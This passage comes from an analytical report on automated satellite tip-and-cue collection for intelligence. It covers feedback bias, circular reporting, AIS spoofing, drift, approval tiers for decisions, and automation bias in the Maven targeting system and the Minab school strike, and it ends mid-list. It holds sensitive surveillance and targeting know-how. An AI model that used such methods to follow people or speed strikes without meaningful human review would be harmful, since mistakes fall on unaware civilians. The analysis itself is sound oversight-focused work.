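The design also doesn't distinguish between reasons for refusal. When a request goes unfulfilled, the scheduler tries another owner, which is sensible if the first satellite was busy. But if the first owner refused because the observation was illegal or improper, the same rule would pass the request to someone less careful. The pool would need to identify refusals of this kind and hold those requests for a person to review.

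### Who can stop a decision, and who has the record

The three designs compare as follows. The first two times on the ground come from Auria's studies.

| | On the ground | On board | Across operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 85 minutes from request to delivery in a model; often over a day's notice in practice | 60–90 seconds from first image to second | Minutes, according to Byrne, but this is a goal |
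| Information | Archives, AIS and other sources | The new image and whatever the team uploaded earlier | Alerts and orbits from all members, but not each owner's power or storage |
| Last chance to intervene | Before the command goes up | Before the program starts | Before the second owner's satellite takes the image |
| Record | Ordering system and satellite operator | The satellite, until it sends the data down | Divided among the user, the scheduler and each owner |

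Quicker contact with the ground would not by itself let a person take part in an on-board decision. CogniSAT-6 could send messages through communications satellites at any time, but only at kilobytes per second. At 1 kilobyte per second, a 1-megabyte image would take about 17 minutes to send. In the 90 seconds available, a person could receive the program's conclusion but not the image needed to check it.

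People therefore have to authorise an on-board choice in advance, by approving the classifier, the permitted angles and the places where the program may run. The trawler order requires the duty officer's approval, but an on-board system could almost never wait for it. The agency would have to drop that condition and approve a whole class of images beforehand, without seeing the detection that prompted each one.

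A reviewer can examine the satellite's choice afterwards only if the satellite kept the evidence. Cloud avoidance makes this harder because it is meant to save storage and transmission time by not collecting poor images. If the operator also discards the forward-looking image, nobody can tell whether a cancelled target was really under cloud. A later section covers what the records should contain.

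A federated system leaves more evidence, but that evidence may be split among several organisations. NASA's *FAME* describes the project as allocating tasks "without a central mission controller". Suppose operator A's satellite detects a silent vessel, and operator B's satellite then photographs a harbour outside the permitted area. The cause could be A's position estimate, an error in the request, or B's pointing. An investigator would need A's original image, the pool's request and B's commands, possibly from companies in three countries. The members would have to agree beforehand to keep and release these records.

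Limits on the whole search also need to be tracked in one place. If two satellites each find that the agency has used seven of its eight radar images, each could order one more, for a total of nine. A single counter at the pool would prevent this, but it would remove some of the independence that federation is supposed to give.

### From clouds and volcanoes to intelligence

Cloud avoidance carries over to reconnaissance almost unchanged, since cloud blocks reconnaissance cameras too. The speed is even more useful for ships than for volcanoes. A ship at 15 knots moves only about 700 m in 90 seconds, so a satellite that photographs it twice on one pass is unlikely to lose it. Using a broad, coarse sensor to direct a narrow, sharp one also carries over directly, as do replacement requests.

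Identification is much harder to transfer. CogniSAT-6's camera has pixels of about 5 m, so the 38 m trawler T would be fewer than eight pixels long. That may be enough to detect a vessel, but the trawler order requires imagery at 0.3 to 0.5 m to identify it. To recognise that the vessel is not transmitting, the satellite also needs current AIS data, from its own receiver or from the ground. Byrne lists ships that have switched off their tracking systems among FAME's possible targets and promises "No analyst in the middle", but the announcement gives no error rates for detecting them.

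A volcano stays at known coordinates, whereas a ship's crew can try to avoid observation by changing course or broadcasting a false position. Mistakes about cloud are easy to recognise in the next image, but a mistake about a ship's identity can persist and bring suspicion on the people aboard.

Research on tracking is closer to this problem. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (Niziolek, Draves and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which satellites bid for observations, and one satellite takes charge of each object's track, combines new data into it and shares the result with the others. Making one satellite responsible for each estimate would make double counting easier to avoid. *Dynamic Distributed Constraint Optimization and Metareasoning for Continual, Large-Scale Satellite Operations* (2026) deals with how satellites can redistribute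 work without ground control when requests change or a satellite fails.

Secrecy limits federation more than any of these technical problems. A scientist loses nothing if every operator learns that a volcano is active, but an intelligence agency that requests observations of a port through a shared pool reveals its interest in that port. A sudden burst of follow-up requests also reveals that it has found something. An agency could hide its requests among many others or restrict the pool to trusted owners, but restricting the pool would leave fewer satellites and lengthen waits. The on-board design avoids this exposure because the tip never leaves the satellite, but it also prevents anyone from intervening between tip and cue.

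## How a loop misleads itself, and how to detect and correct it

When nobody checks the step from tip to cue, the system's earlier choices determine most of the evidence it receives later. An error can then last a long time, because the system may never order the image that would expose it. Developers have to plan for at least four such problems: the system may look mainly where it has looked before, its own reports may come back to it looking like new information, someone may plant false evidence, and conditions may change while the software keeps using its old error rates.

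### Feedback bias

Suppose smuggling is equally common at two ports, P and Q. By chance, past records show six incidents at P and four at Q. The system takes one image a day and picks the port at random, with probability proportional to its recorded incidents, so P starts with a 60% chance. The system adds an incident to a port's record only when an image shows one.

Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The urn starts with six red balls for P and four black balls for Q. Someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same colour. Each new ball stands for a recorded incident. Empty images slow the process but don't change its eventual outcome.

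The next recorded incident has a 0.6 probability of being at P, because P gets 60% of the looks and the true rates are equal. That would make the record 7 to 4 and raise P's share to 63.6%. Otherwise the record becomes 6 to 5, and P's share falls to 54.5%. P's expected share is therefore 0.6 × 63.6% + 0.4 × 54.5% = 60%, unchanged. The same holds after every later incident, so on average the shares don't move towards the correct 50%.

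In each run, P's share wanders at first and then settles at a level that depends on luck. The final share follows a Beta(6, 4) distribution, whose parameters are the starting counts. P has a 75% chance of ending up with more than half of the looks, and a 27% chance of more than 70%. The chance of settling within five percentage points of 50% is only about 20%. A longer history makes the error harder to escape. If the starting counts were 600 and 400, P's share would almost certainly settle between 55% and 65%.

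If the system instead always looks at the port with the most recorded incidents, P gets every image from the first day. Q's count stays at four, even if smuggling is ten times as common at Q.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used urn models in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* to study software that decides where police should patrol. One such program, PredPol, adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate in that area, and the effect fades over time. PredPol's records include both discovered incidents, which officers observe on patrol, and reported incidents, which residents report regardless of where the police are. Only the discovered incidents depend directly on where the software sent the officers.

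Ensign and colleagues proved that if the software learns only from discovered incidents, any difference in the true rates eventually sends every patrol to the area with the higher rate, even if the rates are 10% and 11%. But this can take a very long time. In the basic urn model, the larger count grows roughly as the smaller one to the power 1.1 at these rates, so the larger share would typically take billions of incidents to reach 90%. When two areas are this similar, the practical problem is that the starting imbalance persists.

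The records that start the loop can exaggerate the difference in crime between areas. Ensign and colleagues used police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and separate estimates of actual drug use. The area with the most records had 609 incidents and a randomly chosen area had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. The estimated true rates were 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. Patrols allocated in proportion to those rates would spend 61% of their time in the first area. In 1,000 simulated runs using only discovered incidents, the first area's share of patrols in the urn model moved towards 100%.

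When reported incidents are included and have the same weight as discovered ones, the formula in the paper gives the first area a share of about 66%, which is much closer to the correct 61% than the result without them. This assumes that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere.

The correction is to discard some of the discovered incidents. If 90% of patrols go to one of two areas, the software keeps only 10% of the incidents that officers discover there, and 90% of those they discover in the other. With this change, the urn settled at the true ratio. PredPol's predictions had fluctuated wildly between one-year simulations. With the correction, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the right share.

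Discarding data is wasteful, and Ensign and colleagues note that weighting it instead has the same effect. An incident found where the system had a 10% chance of looking would count as ten, and one found where it had a 90% chance would count as 1.1. Both methods require the system to record the probability of each look, and both fail if it has no chance of looking in some places.

Later studies mostly confirm the feedback but show that the remedy doesn't always work. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. In one, Chapman and colleagues ran PredPol on crimes scattered at random, and hot spots appeared within 48 simulated days. No hot spots formed when they removed the feedback. In another, Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá using only victims' reports. The software still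 predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims report less, so relying on reported incidents is a safeguard only if people report crime at similar rates across districts.

A field trial of a similar model found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when the algorithm chose the hot spots and days when human analysts did. But as Semsar and colleagues point out, the trial didn't examine how patrols concentrate as the algorithm is used over a long period.

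Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting rates. They compared PredPol with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers where recorded crime is densest. The traditional method had similar feedback problems. PredPol was the most accurate on average in seven of the eight combinations and spread police most evenly across neighbourhoods in six. Semsar and colleagues still concluded that PredPol amplified bias faster and might do worse in the long run. The evidence for that is mixed, since on one measure of racial bias, a hot-spot method that used only the last month's records worsened fastest in five of the eight combinations. In some cases the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias can't be assumed from studies of other cities.

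### How far the police analogy applies to satellites

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes an explanation of why the aftershock model works for earthquakes but not for policing: "you have seismographs everywhere". A high-resolution satellite camera is like a police patrol, because it finds incidents only where someone points it. AIS receivers and wide-area radar are partly like seismographs, because they detect ships in places that nobody chose to examine. A loop that uses them for tips and the camera only for follow-up should be less prone to feedback bias than one that learns from its own photographs.

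Satellites also produce a record of images that show no incidents, which a crime database usually lacks. If 60 images of P showed six incidents and 40 images of Q showed four, dividing incidents by images gives 10% for both ports, and the imbalance disappears. This correction takes almost no extra work, provided the system keeps the images without incidents and excludes those where cloud hid the port.

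If incident counts aren't divided by the number of images, false alarms alone can sustain the bias. Suppose there is no smuggling at either port and the detector has a 5% false-alarm rate. Then 600 images of port P produce about 30 false incidents and 400 images of port Q produce about 20, so the recorded incidents have the same 60:40 split as the images.

US analysts appear to have made a similar mistake before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In spring 2002 they saw more of the tanker trucks they associated with chemical weapons and took this as a sign that Iraq had resumed production. But the United States had begun photographing suspected sites much more often that March, and some of the sites had no regular earlier images for comparison. At least part of the apparent increase in trucks may have come from taking more photographs.

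Dividing incidents by images gives an unreliable rate when there are few images. One incident in ten images gives a rate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. With no images, the rate cannot be calculated.

### What a 10% random share costs and what it can detect

The system can reserve some of its observations for random assignment, called an exploration budget, so that it keeps collecting evidence from neglected places. Suppose a system monitors 50 ports with 1,000 images a month and reserves 100 of them for exploration, two for each port on random days. Of the directed images, 20% show an incident, compared with 5% of the random ones.

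If all 1,000 images were directed, the system would find 200 incidents. With the random share, it finds 900 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.05 = 185, a loss of 7.5%. In general, if r is the random share, p the success rate of directed images and q that of random ones:

loss = r × (1 − q/p)

The loss from exploration can't exceed 10% here. It is smaller if the system ranks ports poorly, and would be zero if directed looks did no better than random ones.

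The 100 random images work well for detecting a general error. Suppose the system's estimates imply one incident in these images, but five appear. If the estimates were right, five or more would appear less than 1% of the time, so the system is almost certainly underestimating some ports. If the random images show no incidents, the average rate across the 50 ports is probably below 3%.

Identifying a neglected port takes much longer. Suppose one port has an incident rate of 20%, the same as the ports the system checks most, but gets only its two random looks a month. The chance of finding at least one incident there is 36% after one month and 93% after six.

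Those figures assume a perfect detector. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a port with no incidents has a 46% chance of producing at least one alarm in those six months. The system therefore has to check each alarm with a second image, which adds about ten images a month in this example, half of them for false alarms.

Random images are nearly useless for catching very rare events. If only one image in 10,000 would show the event, 100 random images have a 1% chance of catching it in a given month. Reserving a random share also makes little sense within a small order. The trawler order allows eight radar images, and 10% of that is less than one, so an agency would have to set the share aside across all its orders. It would still need permission to observe the place shown in each random image.

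An alarm on concentrated tasking can give an earlier warning. Semsar and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If all 50 ports get the same number of images, the coefficient is 0, and if one port gets them all, it is 0.98. A rising coefficient isn't proof of bias, since a real crisis also justifies concentration. The rise is most suspicious when a port's share of images keeps growing while the number of incidents per image stays flat. The alarm should then prompt an officer to check neglected ports, which wastes the officer's time if the concentration turns out to be justified.

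### The system's own report comes back as news

Counting one observation twice makes an estimate overconfident, as in the earlier example of the repeated port image. The duplicate is harder to recognise when it has passed through other organisations and come back in different words, a problem intelligence officers call circular reporting.

The claim that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger is a well-documented example. The dates of the first two reports below come from the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, and most of the rest from the Los Angeles Times' *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn’t Die*.

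1. On 15 October 2001, the CIA reported that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. The information came from a foreign intelligence service.
2. On 5 February 2002, the CIA issued a second report with more detail, including the supposed text of the agreement. It came from the same service.
3. A week later, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) put out its own report under a title that presented the sale of 500 tons a year as fact.
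4. The CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. He found little evidence of a sale. Even so, most analysts thought his report made the original claim more credible, as the US Senate's intelligence committee found in *Niger Conclusions*.
5. In September 2002, the DIA and the British government each published a claim that Iraq was seeking uranium.
6. In October, an Italian former spy, Rocco Martino, offered the underlying documents to a journalist, who took them to the US embassy in Rome. Copies then reached several US agencies.
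7. In January 2003, President Bush repeated the claim in a speech and attributed it to the British.
8. In February, US officials gave copies to the International Atomic Energy Agency. An inspector found through an internet search that one letter cited an outdated constitution, and the agency declared the documents false in March.

The Los Angeles Times concluded that the seemingly independent reports all derived from Martino's forgeries. An unnamed US official described it as "the same bad information coming in different doors". The conclusion about Britain remains disputed. British officials said they had more than one source and hadn't seen the forgeries until March 2003, while Martino said Italy's spy service had passed them the file.

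French intelligence caught the repetition by comparing details. The CIA's questions in mid-2002 mentioned 500 tons and a meeting in 1999, and both details matched papers that Martino had already tried to sell to the French.

A closed loop can go through these steps much faster, and the original report may be its own. In the earlier example, the system places the missing ship at port B with a probability of 0.42. Suppose it reports this to a partner agency, whose analyst enters "ship possibly at B" in a shared database. The system treats the entry as a new report, six times as likely to appear if the ship is at B as if it isn't, and uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability to 0.81. It sends out an update, another partner repeats it, and the probability rises to 0.96. That passes the 95% threshold at which the coastguard would send its boat, although no sensor has observed port B.

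Provenance tags can stop this. Each image gets a permanent identifier, and every estimate or report carries the identifiers of all the observations behind it. When the partner's entry arrives, its tag lists only the empty image of port A and the records of the ship's habits. The system has already counted both, so it gives the entry no weight and the probability stays at 0.42. If the partner had added a photograph of its own, the tag would list a new identifier, and the system would count only that photograph.

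Tags are easily lost, for example when an analyst retypes a report and leaves the tag out. The safest rule is to give an untagged report no weight in the estimate until someone establishes its origin, though the report can still prompt a new observation. This rule will sometimes keep independent, true reports out of the estimate. Tags also can't prove that a document is genuine. They would have shown that the Niger reports shared an origin, but someone would still have had to check the letter.

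They also let the system find and recalculate every estimate that relied on a source that turns out to be false. People did this badly in the Niger case. The National Intelligence Council, which represents the US agencies jointly, circulated a memorandum in April 2003 that called the documents a fabrication. But according to *Niger Conclusions*, neither the CIA nor the DIA had published a correction of its earlier assessments outside its own agency. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) also blamed "repetition of questionable data" for overstatement in the president's pre-war briefings.

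### Deception

The tanker *Skipper* shows how easily a ship can mislead a system that relies on AIS. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) identifies two periods in 2025 when the crew probably broadcast false positions. On 6 July, a radar satellite passed over the position the ship was broadcasting in the Persian Gulf. No vessel was there, though the 333 m *Skipper* should have been obvious. From late October to early December, the ship's signal showed it drifting off Guyana, but a photograph from 18 November showed it at an oil terminal in Venezuela.

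Someone can also invent a track for a ship that isn't broadcasting. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes false tracks for nearly 100 suspected naval vessels in 2020 and 2021, and satellite images confirmed that 15 of them were false. One track showed the British aircraft carrier HMS *Queen Elizabeth* and five other warships off Ireland, but a satellite image from the same day showed none of them there. Wherever the analysts could compare a suspicious track with an image, no ship was there. When they checked the same vessels during periods of normal signals, the ships were where their signals placed them, which is good evidence that the method separates real tracks from false ones.

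Some of the false data was recognisable by its recorded source. The analysts had first noticed false positions for sailboats in a simulated race, whose organisers had fed them into a public AIS site that passes data on to other services. The records placed the boats hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic but listed the receivers as shore antennas, which have a range of at most about 60 miles. The false naval positions also came only from land antennas, not satellites. A program can easily test for such contradictions, but a forger who knows about the test can make the next track more consistent.

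In a closed loop, a false ship position may send a camera to an empty patch of sea, and it may remove suspicion from the ship's real location. The first error uses up one image and can expose the deception, provided the software includes a false signal among its possible explanations. If its only explanation is that the ship left, it will search the surrounding sea and keep collecting images of the wrong area.

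#### Drawing the satellites away

India's nuclear tests in May 1998 involved deception aimed at satellite tasking. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) recounts that US analysts had detected preparations for an earlier test in 1995, and that the US ambassador showed the Indian government the satellite images to make it stop. India learned from the images which signs the analysts looked for. In 1998, crews at the Pokhran test site worked at night, put heavy equipment back in its usual place by dawn and hid the shafts under camouflage netting.

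India also set up a decoy for the satellites at a missile range more than a thousand miles away. Crews there prepared to test a short-range missile, but added equipment that made it look like a test of the Agni, a much more important ballistic missile. US satellites reportedly concentrated on the range and took few or no images of Pokhran. Seismic stations were the first to detect the nuclear tests.

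How much the diversion mattered is uncertain. *India able to evade satellites* (Diamond, 1998) reported that recent images of Pokhran had shown nothing unusual, so no imagery analyst responsible for India was on alert when the first clear signs appeared. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US records, says imagery could have given early warning but nobody analysed it in time. Both accounts imply that the satellites were still photographing the site, so the concealment and the delay in analysing the images may have mattered more than the diversion.

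Automation would help with part of this, because software can examine every image as soon as it arrives. But it could also make diversion easier. If an adversary works out which signs trigger a cue, a few trucks in the right place may be enough to redirect a satellite within minutes, and the trick can be repeated. A sensible precaution is to schedule some looks at important sites, let no tip displace them, and vary their timing so that crews can't simply work between passes. The drawback is that these looks can't be reassigned even in a real emergency elsewhere.

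Confirmation from an independent sensor is the strongest defence in both cases. The crew of the *Skipper* could falsify the ship's radio signal much more easily than the radar reflection of a 333 m hull, and seismographs could detect the shock from India's test at Pokhran even though netting hid the shaft from cameras. A second optical satellite would have added much less there, because the netting would have hidden the shaft from it too. An extra sensor adds cost and delay, so an agency might require one only before an alert leads to action or takes over a large share of the tasking.

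The system can also test a rival hypothesis before it accepts the one it rates most likely. For the *Skipper*, the two hypotheses are that the ship is drifting off Guyana, and that it is elsewhere and the signal is false. An image of the broadcast position can distinguish the two, because only the first predicts a very large ship there. The standing order could require one such image before the system accepts any long AIS track as true. This check uses an image that might have gone to a more valuable target, and it requires someone to write a rival hypothesis that makes a definite prediction.

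A general claim that an adversary is being deceptive can explain any result. Before the Iraq war, some US analysts dismissed signs that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for rockets as a cover story for a nuclear programme. Evidence that the tubes were for rockets then counted as evidence that they were for centrifuges, so no observation could have changed the conclusion. A useful deception hypothesis has to specify what a particular sensor would find if it were true, and what would count against it.

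### Drift

The system's estimates can go wrong even if nobody deceives it. Drift occurs when the world or the sensor changes but the software stays as confident as before. According to Global Fishing Watch, US Navy policy shifted towards using AIS in busy waters after two collisions in 2017. Software trained on earlier data could flag the new signals as unusual, although only the policy had changed. SkyTruth reports that interference with satellite navigation has become more common. This interference makes the AIS positions of honest ships jump, so a rule that matches radar detections to signals within 2 km will make more ships appear silent than before. A camera can also lose sharpness with age, or a supplier can change how it processes images.

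False alarms caused by drift tend to come to light because the system orders a second image and finds nothing, but misses tend to stay hidden. If the detector stops recognising the ships at a port, the system records fewer incidents there, checks the port less often and so has even fewer chances to notice the problem. Its reports may even look better, with fewer alerts and the same high confidence.

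To detect misses, the developers need ships whose presence they can establish without the detector, such as ships that broadcast AIS. If the detector should find 90% of ships, it should find about 45 of 50 broadcasting ships in recent images. If it finds only 30, something has clearly changed. Detecting a smaller decline takes more data. By chance, a detector that still finds 90% of ships would find 40 or fewer out of 50 about 2% of the time, but 8 or fewer out of 10 about 26% of the time. The check is easy to run because it uses existing images, but it can miss a decline that affects only silent ships, which may be smaller or of a different type.

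Regular images of a familiar place help find the cause. If the detector starts to miss ships at a harbour where nothing has changed, the fault is probably in the sensor or the processing. If it fails only at one distant port, the cause is more likely to be the ships or surroundings there. Until the developers fix the problem, the software should use the lower detection rate in its calculations.

Another common remedy is to discard old data. In the simulations by Ensign and colleagues, PredPol used only the previous 180 days of data. A shorter window lets a system adapt faster to change, but it leaves fewer incidents to learn from and can worsen feedback bias. If the records for port Q expire while the system observes other ports, Q's count can fall to zero, and a rule that assigns looks in proportion to past incidents will then never choose Q again. A shorter window therefore makes it more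 important to assign a share of looks at random.

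## Which decisions people must review, and whether they can

Random looks, provenance tags and second sensors catch some of a loop's errors automatically. People have to catch the rest, but they can't check everything, since a system that watches 10,000 vessels a day can raise about 110 alerts. Whoever runs the loop has to decide which steps need a person's approval, and make sure that person has enough time and evidence to refuse.

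### Approval by consequence

A sensible rule is to demand more approval where a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo. The system's own confidence is a poor guide, because a detector with outdated error rates can be confident and wrong. For the six decisions that matter most, the rule might work like this:

| Decision | Who approves | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat image of the same place with the same sensor | Nobody, up to a fixed number | The system goes ahead |
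| New area | Duty officer | The system waits |
| More intrusive sensor | Duty officer, for each image | No image |
| Following an identifiable person | Senior officer and legal adviser, in writing | No collection |
| Report sent outside the team | Analyst, except for urgent safety warnings | The report waits |
| Use for a strike | Commanders outside the loop, with recent and independent evidence | No strike |

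An unnecessary repeat image of a harbour wastes about $1,000 at the trawler order's placeholder price. Requiring an officer to approve every repeat would leave less attention for more important decisions, so repeats can be exempt from approval. The exemption needs a cap because images that are harmless individually can reveal more together. Sixty photographs show when each crew works, not just which boats are in port. Repetition also increases the bias towards familiar places. Once the system reaches the cap, it needs an officer's approval to take more.

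Requiring an officer to approve each new area guards against a search that grows gradually. The area that could contain the trawler T grows every hour, and an officer who approves each extension can see how large the search has become. But waiting for approval also does the most damage at this step, because the system requests a new area when the ship has probably left the old one. An agency can approve a list of likely places in advance, as in the CASTT demonstration, but this works only for ships whose habits it knows.

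A more intrusive sensor reveals more about the people being observed. A 5 m radar image shows that a vessel is present, while a 0.3 m photograph may show what its crew is doing. But the sharper image is often what clears an innocent ship. If T's transmitter is broken and its nets are stowed, refusing the photograph leaves T under suspicion and may lead to several more radar images. The officer should consider what the photograph could rule out as well as what it would reveal.

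Following an identifiable person needs a higher level of approval because a mistake affects someone who usually doesn't know about it and can't object. Even a 0.3 m image won't show a face, but a ship register, an address or a phone record can connect a boat to its owner. It is hard to define when this approval should be required. T has a registered owner and a captain, so a broad definition would cover every identified ship and give the senior officer too many requests to review. A narrower definition would apply when the system starts collecting to learn where a particular person is or what they do.

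Reports are hard to recall once they leave the team, and a partner's copy can come back looking like new information. Some agencies already send out certain reports without human review. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, said in 2025 that "no human hands" took part in producing and distributing some of its standardised products. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war, reports that the NGA had created a standard label for AI-generated products. Readers can see from the label that software wrote the report, but the label doesn't include an error rate. Whitworth's remark was about reports, so it isn't evidence that the agency's software orders images or approves strikes without people.

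Speed can justify sending some reports unreviewed. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the US Air Force's special operations command, credited AI with cutting the time it takes threat intelligence to reach aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A five-minute review would erase a good part of that gain, while a false warning usually leads only to a detour. The exemption from review should depend on how people use the report, since a commander could also use the position in the warning to aim a missile.

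Use for a strike is the only decision in the table that can kill people directly, and nobody can reverse it. Supporters of faster targeting argue that a missile launcher may move or fire while officers are still checking. This argument is serious when the target is a mobile launcher, but much weaker when it is a building, which will still be there the next day.

### How long the reviews take

Reviewing 110 alerts a day at five minutes each takes 550 minutes, or a little over nine hours, which is more than one officer's shift. A post staffed around the clock has enough hours, since the alerts would fill only 38% of the day, but it needs about five people on 40-hour weeks.

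Alerts also arrive in batches. If one radar pass over a busy coast produced 60, a single officer would not open the last one for almost five hours. Under the trawler order, no answer within 15 minutes counts as a refusal, so the officer would answer three in time and the other 57 would lapse.

The agency could let the system check each alert with a second sensor first. If the two sensors' errors are independent, about 10 alerts remain, and the officer needs only 50 minutes to review them. But at $1,000 an image, the automatic checks would cost about $109,000 a day. If the officer instead spent nine hours reviewing the alerts first and could reject 80 of the 100 false ones from existing records, the agency would save $80,000 of that. The exemption for routine images therefore makes most sense when images are cheap, and the agency could require approval for images above a certain price.

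A five-minute delay matters little if the image takes hours to arrive. It would add 6% to the 85-minute median in Auria's model of the fastest possible service, and less than 0.4% to the day or more of notice that one real operator typically needed. A ship at 15 knots moves 2.3 km in five minutes. The tip-and-cue framework discounts an image's value by about 18% an hour, so the delay would reduce that value by less than 2%.

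The exception is a check that makes the request miss a satellite pass, which could turn a five-minute delay into one of several hours. To avoid this, the system could place a provisional order and cancel it if the officer refuses, provided the satellite operator allows cancellations.

A five-minute check is impossible on board a satellite. CogniSAT-6 had 60 to 90 seconds between its first and second images. A satellite in low orbit moves about 2,100 km over the ground in five minutes, leaving its target far behind. Since people have to approve on-board decisions in advance, the agency should limit the program to choices such as avoiding cloud or repeating an image of a permitted place, and should not let it decide by itself to follow a person.

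### Automation bias

An officer with enough time may still approve whatever the software recommends without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. In 1988, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, names automation bias as a primary cause. By her account, the ship's Aegis combat system displayed the airliner with the icon of a fighter, and the crew fired despite data that contradicted the icon.

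The Navy's investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew had misread accurate data under stress. The crew had the information it needed to recognise the mistake, but keeping people in the loop did not prevent it.

Experiments have reproduced the problem in calmer conditions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. On the monitoring task, these participants did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to announce and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

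*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a larger experiment in a military setting. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answer after receiving a recommendation, which was described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

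This could mean that a short introduction to AI makes officers more likely to trust it too much, but the experiment doesn't show what a training course would do, because it compared people who already differed in how much they knew about AI. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives were at stake.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training or instructions can't prevent it. Accountability seems more promising. In a second experiment, published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that participants made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. None of these three experiments tested intelligence analysts working through real alerts, so the size of the effect in a satellite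 operation is uncertain.

A small change in the officer's behaviour can have a large effect. Suppose an officer who judges each case independently rejects 80 of the 100 false alerts a day, while one who relies on the software rejects 40. The second officer lets through 60 false alerts instead of 20, so the agency pays for 40 more useless images a day. In both cases, a log that records only approvals would show that an officer reviewed every alert.

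The agency can ask the officer to record a judgement before seeing the software's recommendation, and can show the officer the underlying image instead of just a confidence figure. This takes longer, so it is easier to do for a few important decisions than for all 110 alerts.

### The Maven Smart System

The US military has tried human review on a much larger scale with Maven. Project Maven began in 2017 as recognition software to help analysts search drone footage. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines the output of such software with other data and helps staff plan operations.

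The system combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Newsmax lists sensor data, satellite imagery, intelligence on enemy troops and the locations of deployed forces. In a demonstration described by Newsmax, the system turned an observed threat into a targeting plan, assessed the available assets and gave a commander options. Anthropic's language model Claude provided what The Washington Institute calls an additional reasoning layer. Anthropic and the Pentagon are disputing its permitted uses.

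It is unclear whether Maven can also order new observations. The available assets might include sensors, but these accounts don't describe the system choosing where to point a satellite next. Maven is therefore better evidence about how people review a machine's recommendations than about closed-loop collection.

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by an international relations scholar and former Navy intelligence officer, classifies Maven as a decision support system. Unlike a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, such a system leaves the final choice to people. How much control this gives them depends on how long they have to decide.

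In the war that began on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute. The first figure averages one target every 86 seconds. Each target may have had more than 86 seconds of review, because staff can prepare a list of fixed targets in advance. But the officials who described the Pentagon's internal review to the Los Angeles Times said that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes.

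Much higher rates may be possible. According to Airwars, Whitworth said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Vision of Humanity, a website on peace and conflict research, describes the same number as a goal, equivalent to one decision every 3.6 seconds. Spending five minutes checking each decision at that rate would occupy 83 people at all times. Whitworth also said that a 20-person team using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

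Human review of targets can become a formality. Airwars quotes an Israeli intelligence source on Lavender, a program that at one stage marked 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas. The procedure required a human decision, but the source spent 20 seconds on each target and said the human added nothing beyond "a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. This is one person's account of one period.

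### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the Iran war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Other counts are higher. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 deaths, based on UN and Iranian officials, and TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'* gives The New York Times' figure of 175.

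The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Livingstone cites Amnesty International, which analysed satellite images and found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. According to the Los Angeles Times, a commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

The Pentagon has not published its findings. Most of what is known about the investigation comes from officials who spoke anonymously to The New York Times in March and to Bloomberg later in the year. The Los Angeles Times carried Bloomberg's account in September, and several other outlets summarised it, so their articles don't confirm it independently. Together, the two accounts give this sequence:

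1. The main military database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.
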